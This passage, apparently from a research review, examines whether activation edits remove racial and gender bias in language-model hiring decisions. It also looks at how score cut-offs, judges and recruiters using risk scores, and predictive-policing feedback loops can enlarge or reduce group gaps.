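Nguyen and Tan both swapped and averaged values, and included random subspaces. Karvonen and Marks only moved applicants to the midpoint, and report no test with random directions. The small losses on the knowledge test suggest that the edit did little general damage, but a model could answer quiz questions normally and still judge applicants differently. The college test has a similar weakness, and would be stronger if it also compared two mostly White colleges of different prestige, since an edit specific to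 race should not change the gap between their applicants.

The possibility of a new, offsetting effect comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They show that a learned subspace can change a model's output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and then calculates:

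Output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output is always x, and it depends on the third number. The first number has no effect, and the second could have one but is always zero.

Now suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run with an input of 5, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The original numbers are (1, 0, 1) and the source's are (5, 0, 5). The patch adds 2 to each of the first two numbers, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network stores its input in this direction.

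Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, on sentences where the model must choose between two names. Replacing the activations of one whole layer slightly helped it choose correctly, but replacing them along only a single learned direction cut its preference for the right name by 47%. That drop shrank to 14% when the researchers excluded the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. An edit in the residual stream, the running total that the layers share, did much better on this check, and the researchers consider such edits less prone to the problem.

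In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that such results reflect how networks store information and are not illusions. They calculate that even the normal route, through the third number, would fail the check, because the patch would keep only 20% of its effect. That figure depends on how they scale the patch. If the patch fully replaces the value along the remaining direction, it keeps its full effect, but then the inactive route passes too. Either way, the check cannot single out the normal route in this small network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this network, but think it is more meaningful in a real model, where the routes run through different components.

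Wu, Geiger and colleagues also note that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they count as finding nothing. That reply would not apply to Gemma, where accuracy was 85%. Nguyen and Tan also searched the residual stream, so an inactive route is a less likely explanation for their Gemma results. In LLaMA, the edit does seem to have added a new effect, since the hiring gap reversed.

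Karvonen and Marks have a different defence, because they calculated their directions from group averages and did not search for whatever changed the decisions most. An offsetting effect would also have had to be about the right strength each time to bring racial gaps of 2, 4, 10 and 12 points close to zero. A simpler explanation is that the edit removed information the models were using. But these points don't show that the information was only about race, or explain why Gemma-3 12B's decisions became more favourable to everyone.

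### Recognising race without acting on it

A model needs to know about race for some tasks, such as looking for discrimination in a company's records. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether they could remove stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B without removing this knowledge. They had the model match names to races, which tests knowledge, and occupations to races, which tests stereotypes. They measured bias by comparing the answers about occupations with an even split between races.

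One study used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. Switching off the features with the largest estimated effect on matching names to races reduced racial bias about occupations by 34%, while accuracy on names fell by 2.1%. The equivalent edit for gender reduced bias by 6.1% and slightly improved accuracy.

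These results suggest that knowledge and stereotypes are partly separable. They also show that the model could still recognise race without the features that seemed most important for it, so a hiring decision might use the remaining features. The same approach increased bias about the education that occupations require by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Switching off features that merely correlated with the answers reduced this bias by about 31%.

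Different cues may also need different edits. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using sentences from clinical notes. Some sentences stated a patient's race, while others gave indirect cues, such as a country, a language or the need for an interpreter. Probes for stated race pointed to words such as "African", while those for indirect cues pointed to words such as "Haiti". An edit based only on racial labels could therefore miss part of what a model infers from a patient's language.

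When the models had to guess race from indirect cues, Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Hu and colleagues reversed the activations of neurons linked to the word "Asian", and the model stopped giving that answer in the cases they had selected. But reversing those activations makes the word itself less likely, so the result does not show that the neurons caused the wrong guesses. The model also had only two other races to choose from. The researchers did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnoses or treatment.

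In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) had a small Llama model answer quiz questions in the role of, for example, an "Asian student". They found that early layers enriched the model's representation of such phrases, and that a few attention heads in the middle layers gave racial words extra weight. The same heads may not matter when the model judges someone else's application, since it was playing the student in these tests.

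In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) argue that tests of outputs understate the associations inside models. They built an expertise direction by subtracting the average activations for novices' sentences from the average for experts' sentences. They then added a detail such as the user's race, sex or income to questions about work. These details shifted the activations along the expertise direction, but race and sex had little effect on the complexity of the answers.

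Fuentes and Mueller showed that the direction can affect hiring by shifting models along it while the models judged the same set of 111 résumés. Pushing Gemma-2-9B towards the novice end cut its hiring rate from 78.4% to 52.7%. But the names on the résumés had little effect on the expertise scores, which averaged between 67.0 and 67.3 for all four combinations of race and sex. Neither these scores nor the hiring rates differed significantly between groups, so in this experiment the internal measure did not reveal a hiring bias that was missing from the outputs.

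The complexity of an answer may also be too crude a measure to detect a real effect. Fuentes and Mueller's argument would be stronger if internal differences on simple prompts predicted which models develop gaps when a prompt includes details about an employer. Karvonen and Marks found hints of this but tested too few models to be confident.

### A test for the most capable models

Karvonen and Marks could measure gaps in commercial models but could edit only open ones, because outsiders have no access to the activations of the others. The commercial models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A developer could settle the question for its own model, or give independent researchers enough access to do so:

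1. Collect prompts that employers really use, with different layouts, jobs and degrees of selectivity. Run each one with and without a warning against discrimination.
2. Find the race and gender directions using some of the prompts, and fix them before testing the others.
3. On the remaining prompts, measure the gaps with no edit, with everyone at the midpoint, with the groups' values swapped, and with edits along random directions.
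4. Check that the model still prefers strong résumés to weak ones, and repeat the test with colleges and languages in place of names.

If swapping the values reversed the gap in most of the new prompts and random edits did not change it, the direction would very likely carry the bias. If the edits worked only in prompts like those in step 2, Nguyen and Tan would be right that each task needs its own direction.

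The test would need many more résumés than the 222 pairs Karvonen and Marks had for each instruction. If changing the name alters 10% of decisions, 222 pairs give a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is too wide to confirm that a gap has fallen below 2 points. A margin of 1 point would require about 3,800 pairs for each prompt and edit.

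## From a model's output to effects on people

Closing a gap between groups in a model's recommendations may help the people it scores a lot or very little. In hiring, for example, an employer's cut-off turns scores into decisions, recruiters follow or overrule those decisions, and the records may train the next model. The gap can grow, shrink or reverse at each of these steps.

### What a cut-off adds

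In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) imagine a company that has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones. A model trained on these decisions, with sex as its only input, gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company then hires everyone with a score of at least 0.50, it hires all the men and none of the women. The gap in hiring rates grows from 2 percentage points to 100, even though the scores match the old hiring rates.

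To separate the two parts of the new gap, Plečko and Bareinboim compare each person's decision (1 for hired, 0 for rejected) with their score:

Margin = decision − score

Gap in decisions = gap in scores + gap in margins

The margin is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman, so the scores contribute 2 points of the gap and the margins 98. Each part can also be divided into direct, indirect and spurious effects. If the Standard Fairness Model holds and the score is the best possible prediction, every effect on the score equals the corresponding effect on the outcome in the records. In that case, the 2 points were already present in the recorded outcomes, and the company's cut-off adds the other 98.

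A cut-off can also change the causes of a gap without changing its size. Suppose half of the women and 70% of the men have a doctorate. The company had hired 60% of women and 70% of men with a doctorate, and 10% of women and 20% of men without one. Overall, it hired 35% of women and 55% of men, and half of this 20-point gap was direct. With a cut-off of 0.50, it hires everyone with a doctorate and nobody else, so it hires 50% of women and 70% of men. The gap is still 20 points, but all of it now comes through the doctorate. Plečko and Bareinboim use a similar example, but their formula would give a 40-point gap here, a result that does not follow from their equations.

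They want regulators to decide separately whether an employer may pass on an inherited difference and whether its cut-off may enlarge it.

The gap grows from 2 points to 100 only if everyone in each group has the same score. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, the same cut-off would pass about 47% of women and 53% of men, a gap of about 5 points. The simulated shortlisting in the PNAS résumé study showed amplification of about that size.

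Plečko and Bareinboim also applied their method to the records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. A model predicted who would die in hospital or stay in intensive care for more than ten days, and an invented rule gave the half with the highest risk the closest monitoring. Black patients were less likely to qualify than white patients with the same recorded characteristics. Part of this direct effect was already present in the outcomes, and the cut-off added to it. But differences in age, chronic illness and condition on admission made Black patients more likely to qualify. The part already present in the outcomes is hard to interpret, because doctors influence how long a patient stays, so the outcomes may reflect unequal treatment.

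### Judges who see a risk score

A cut-off often produces only a recommendation, which a person can reject. Researchers can measure the effect of the recommendation by choosing at random in which cases the person sees it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), this was probably the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges. At a first hearing, the judge either required cash bail or released the person without it. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores with a recommendation. The scores use age and criminal history but not race or sex.

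The researchers wanted to know whether the assessment reduced mistakes. The difficulty is that nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done without that requirement. But they could still calculate the change in each kind of mistake:

Change in mistaken releases = change in the share of people released who then offended

Change in unnecessary bail = −(change in the share of people released who did not offend)

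The second formula works because randomisation gives both halves about the same share of people who would not offend if released. Suppose 60% of cases without the assessment end with the person released and committing no offence, compared with 58% of cases with it. Unnecessary bail must then have risen by 2 points.

The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. Neither kind of mistake changed significantly, either overall or among white or non-white arrestees. If the county had followed the recommendations automatically, it would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, especially from non-white arrestees. A test of the assessment alone would therefore have suggested a harm that did not appear in the judge's decisions.

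However, the trial could have missed a moderate racial effect. If a quarter of each group received cash bail, the margin of error for a change in the racial gap would be about 8 percentage points. The results are also interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a larger trial, in Utah, of the same assessment. They randomised defendants, so that the judge either always or never saw the assessment for a given defendant. The table compares the two trials.

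| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Assessment recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% |
| Judges chose this without seeing the assessment | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Judges chose this after seeing the assessment | 74.4% | 23.6% |

In both Wisconsin and Utah, judges who saw the assessment agreed with it about 6 percentage points more often. In Wisconsin, some decisions became harsher and others more lenient, and the changes almost cancelled out. In Utah, where judges were much harsher than the assessment, release without cash bail rose by 5.3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The recommendations were equally lenient in the two places, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the recommendations alone.

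The Utah totals do not show whether white and non-white defendants benefited equally. A judge's decision can also differ from what happens to the defendant. Some defendants pay their bail and go home, while immigration authorities or another court may keep others in jail after a judge has ordered their release.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, in which they gave child-protection workers an algorithm to help them decide which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency's surveillance of Black children also fell.

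### Choosing applicants with biased advice

These trials tested tools that agencies might use. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how people respond to advice with a known racial bias, in an online experiment with 528 people who made 1,526 usable decisions. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four had similarly good work histories, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

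Participants first chose without advice. They then made three more choices with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased simulated AI recommendations, in random order. The researchers also randomly assigned the direction of the bias, the group compared with white candidates and the status of the job. The moderate bias was based on how three real language models ranked résumés. The table shows the estimates for high-status jobs.

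| Advice | Advice favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | Equal treatment | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

Without advice, participants showed almost no racial preference, but they copied the moderately biased advice nearly exactly. Even people who called the advice poor were influenced by it. When the advice was severely biased against white candidates, they were 44.6 points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs than when they had no advice.

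This is good evidence that a model's bias can persist even when a person makes the final decision. The effect may be a different size in real hiring, though. The candidates were about equally qualified, so following the advice was a reasonable way to choose between them. Participants received a fixed payment and would never work with the people they chose. A recruiter might resist a recommendation to reject someone who was clearly better, and a researcher could test this by varying the difference in qualifications.

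Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether people increase or reduce a model's bias. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched by hand produced lists fairer by gender than those from AI matching alone, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. But Kaya did not randomise the choice of method, and recruiters may use the two methods for different kinds of job.

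### When decisions become data

Decisions can also affect the next version of a model. Pymetrics trained its models on employers' current staff, so people hired on one model's recommendation could become training examples for the next. Researchers have studied this kind of feedback most closely in predictive policing, which uses software and crime records to decide where to send patrols.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records contain 52 crimes in district A and 48 in district B. Each month, the software sends 80% of patrols to the district with more recorded crime. All the patrols together would discover 50 crimes a month in either district, so 80% of them discover 40 in A and the rest discover 10 in B. After one month, the records show 92 crimes in A and 58 in B. The first row of the table continues the calculation. In the second row, residents of each district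 also report 30 crimes a month. In the third, residents report none, but the department divides each district's discoveries by its share of the patrols.

| District A's share of recorded crime | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol discoveries only | 52% | 61% | 66% | 69% | 80% |
| With residents' reports | 52% | 58% | 60% | 61% | 64% |
| Discoveries corrected for patrols | 52% | 51% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 50% |

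Residents' reports weaken the feedback but do not remove it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proved a similar result in a mathematical model. It also showed that correcting the data a system receives can stop the runaway feedback without changing the system.

In this example, the department would have to correct the data and also divide its patrols in proportion to the corrected records. The correction alone adds 50 crimes to each district's total every month, so A always stays 4 ahead and continues to receive 80% of the patrols. Like a hiring cut-off, the rule turns a small difference into a large one.

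Field evidence supports parts of this loop. The Utah trial showed that a score can change officials' decisions. In both bail trials, the decision also affected what could be learned about a person, because nobody can observe how someone required to post bail would have behaved without it. The evidence that a gap grows over several rounds comes mainly from theory and simulation. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites Kristian Lum and William Isaac's finding that PredPol, a commercial system, would send police to mostly Black neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac ran its algorithm on past police records from Oakland and did not follow officers using it.

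*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three policing systems in Baltimore. Racial bias grew over time in most scenarios. In the others, the racial group that received the most police attention changed during the simulation. The study suggests that bias might have grown later in those cases too, but did not run the simulations for longer because underlying crime patterns would also have changed. The systems responded differently to feedback, so a result for one may not apply to another.

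### Whether to act on a test of the model

Some researchers think evidence that a model is biased is enough reason to act. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the team behind the résumé experiment, calls for support for impact assessments and for regulation that covers unintentional harm. A paired test takes days, whereas a trial may take years, during which the model could reject many more people. It is also hard to justify exposing real applicants to a model that researchers already suspect of bias.

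This argument is most convincing when nobody reviews the output. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 figure that 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

Others want a trial of the whole process, because the same model can affect different decision-makers differently. The effect also depends on what people would do without the model. The Associated Press reported that a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for neglect investigations in its first years. But Katherine Rittenhouse and co-authors, in a study accepted for publication in 2026, found that introducing the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in how often reports about them were investigated and how often they were removed from their homes. Both findings can be true if workers had been even more likely to single out Black families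 before. Rittenhouse's study relied on the tool's introduction rather than a randomised trial, so other changes at the agency could explain part of the improvement.

A larger test of the model cannot settle this disagreement. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses about 9 million data points from three language models that ranked résumés, and treats the results as estimates of risk. A dataset of this size can describe the models' behaviour precisely, but it does not include what recruiters do with the rankings.

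If a model scores identical applications differently because of a name, that seems a good enough reason to repair it, particularly when the repair is easy and does not make the model less accurate. To justify removing the model altogether, an employer would need to compare decisions made with and without it, because the people who replace it may be more biased.

### What a decisive trial would need

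For a hiring model, researchers could randomly assign jobs to three conditions, in which recruiters receive no recommendations, recommendations from the current model, or recommendations from a version without the suspected bias pathway. The difference in outcomes between the current model and no recommendations is the model's overall effect. The difference between the current model and the version without the pathway is the pathway's effect. Randomising individual applicants would be less reliable, because applicants for the same job compete for the same interviews, so recommending one applicant can deprive another of an interview.

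The researchers would need these records:

- everything the recruiter saw about each applicant, just as Imai and colleagues obtained the files that Utah's judges had read;
- the model's version, score, cut-off and recommendation, including for applicants whose recommendations nobody saw;
- each applicant's own statement of their race and sex;
- interviews, job offers and later performance at work, including for a random sample of applicants whom the model would have rejected;
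- the data used to train the next version, and the results from at least one round of retraining.

Suppose recruiters interview 20% of applicants, and half of the applicants are women. Even if researchers could randomise individuals, they would need about 25,000 applicants to measure how much the gender gap in interview rates differs between two conditions, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. A margin of 1 point would require about 98,000. Randomising whole jobs would require more applicants, because those applying for the same job tend to have similar results. The pymetrics study covered 3.4 million applicants, so a large vendor could recruit enough people. It would also need the cooperation of employers, who decide whom to interview and hold the records of the outcomes.
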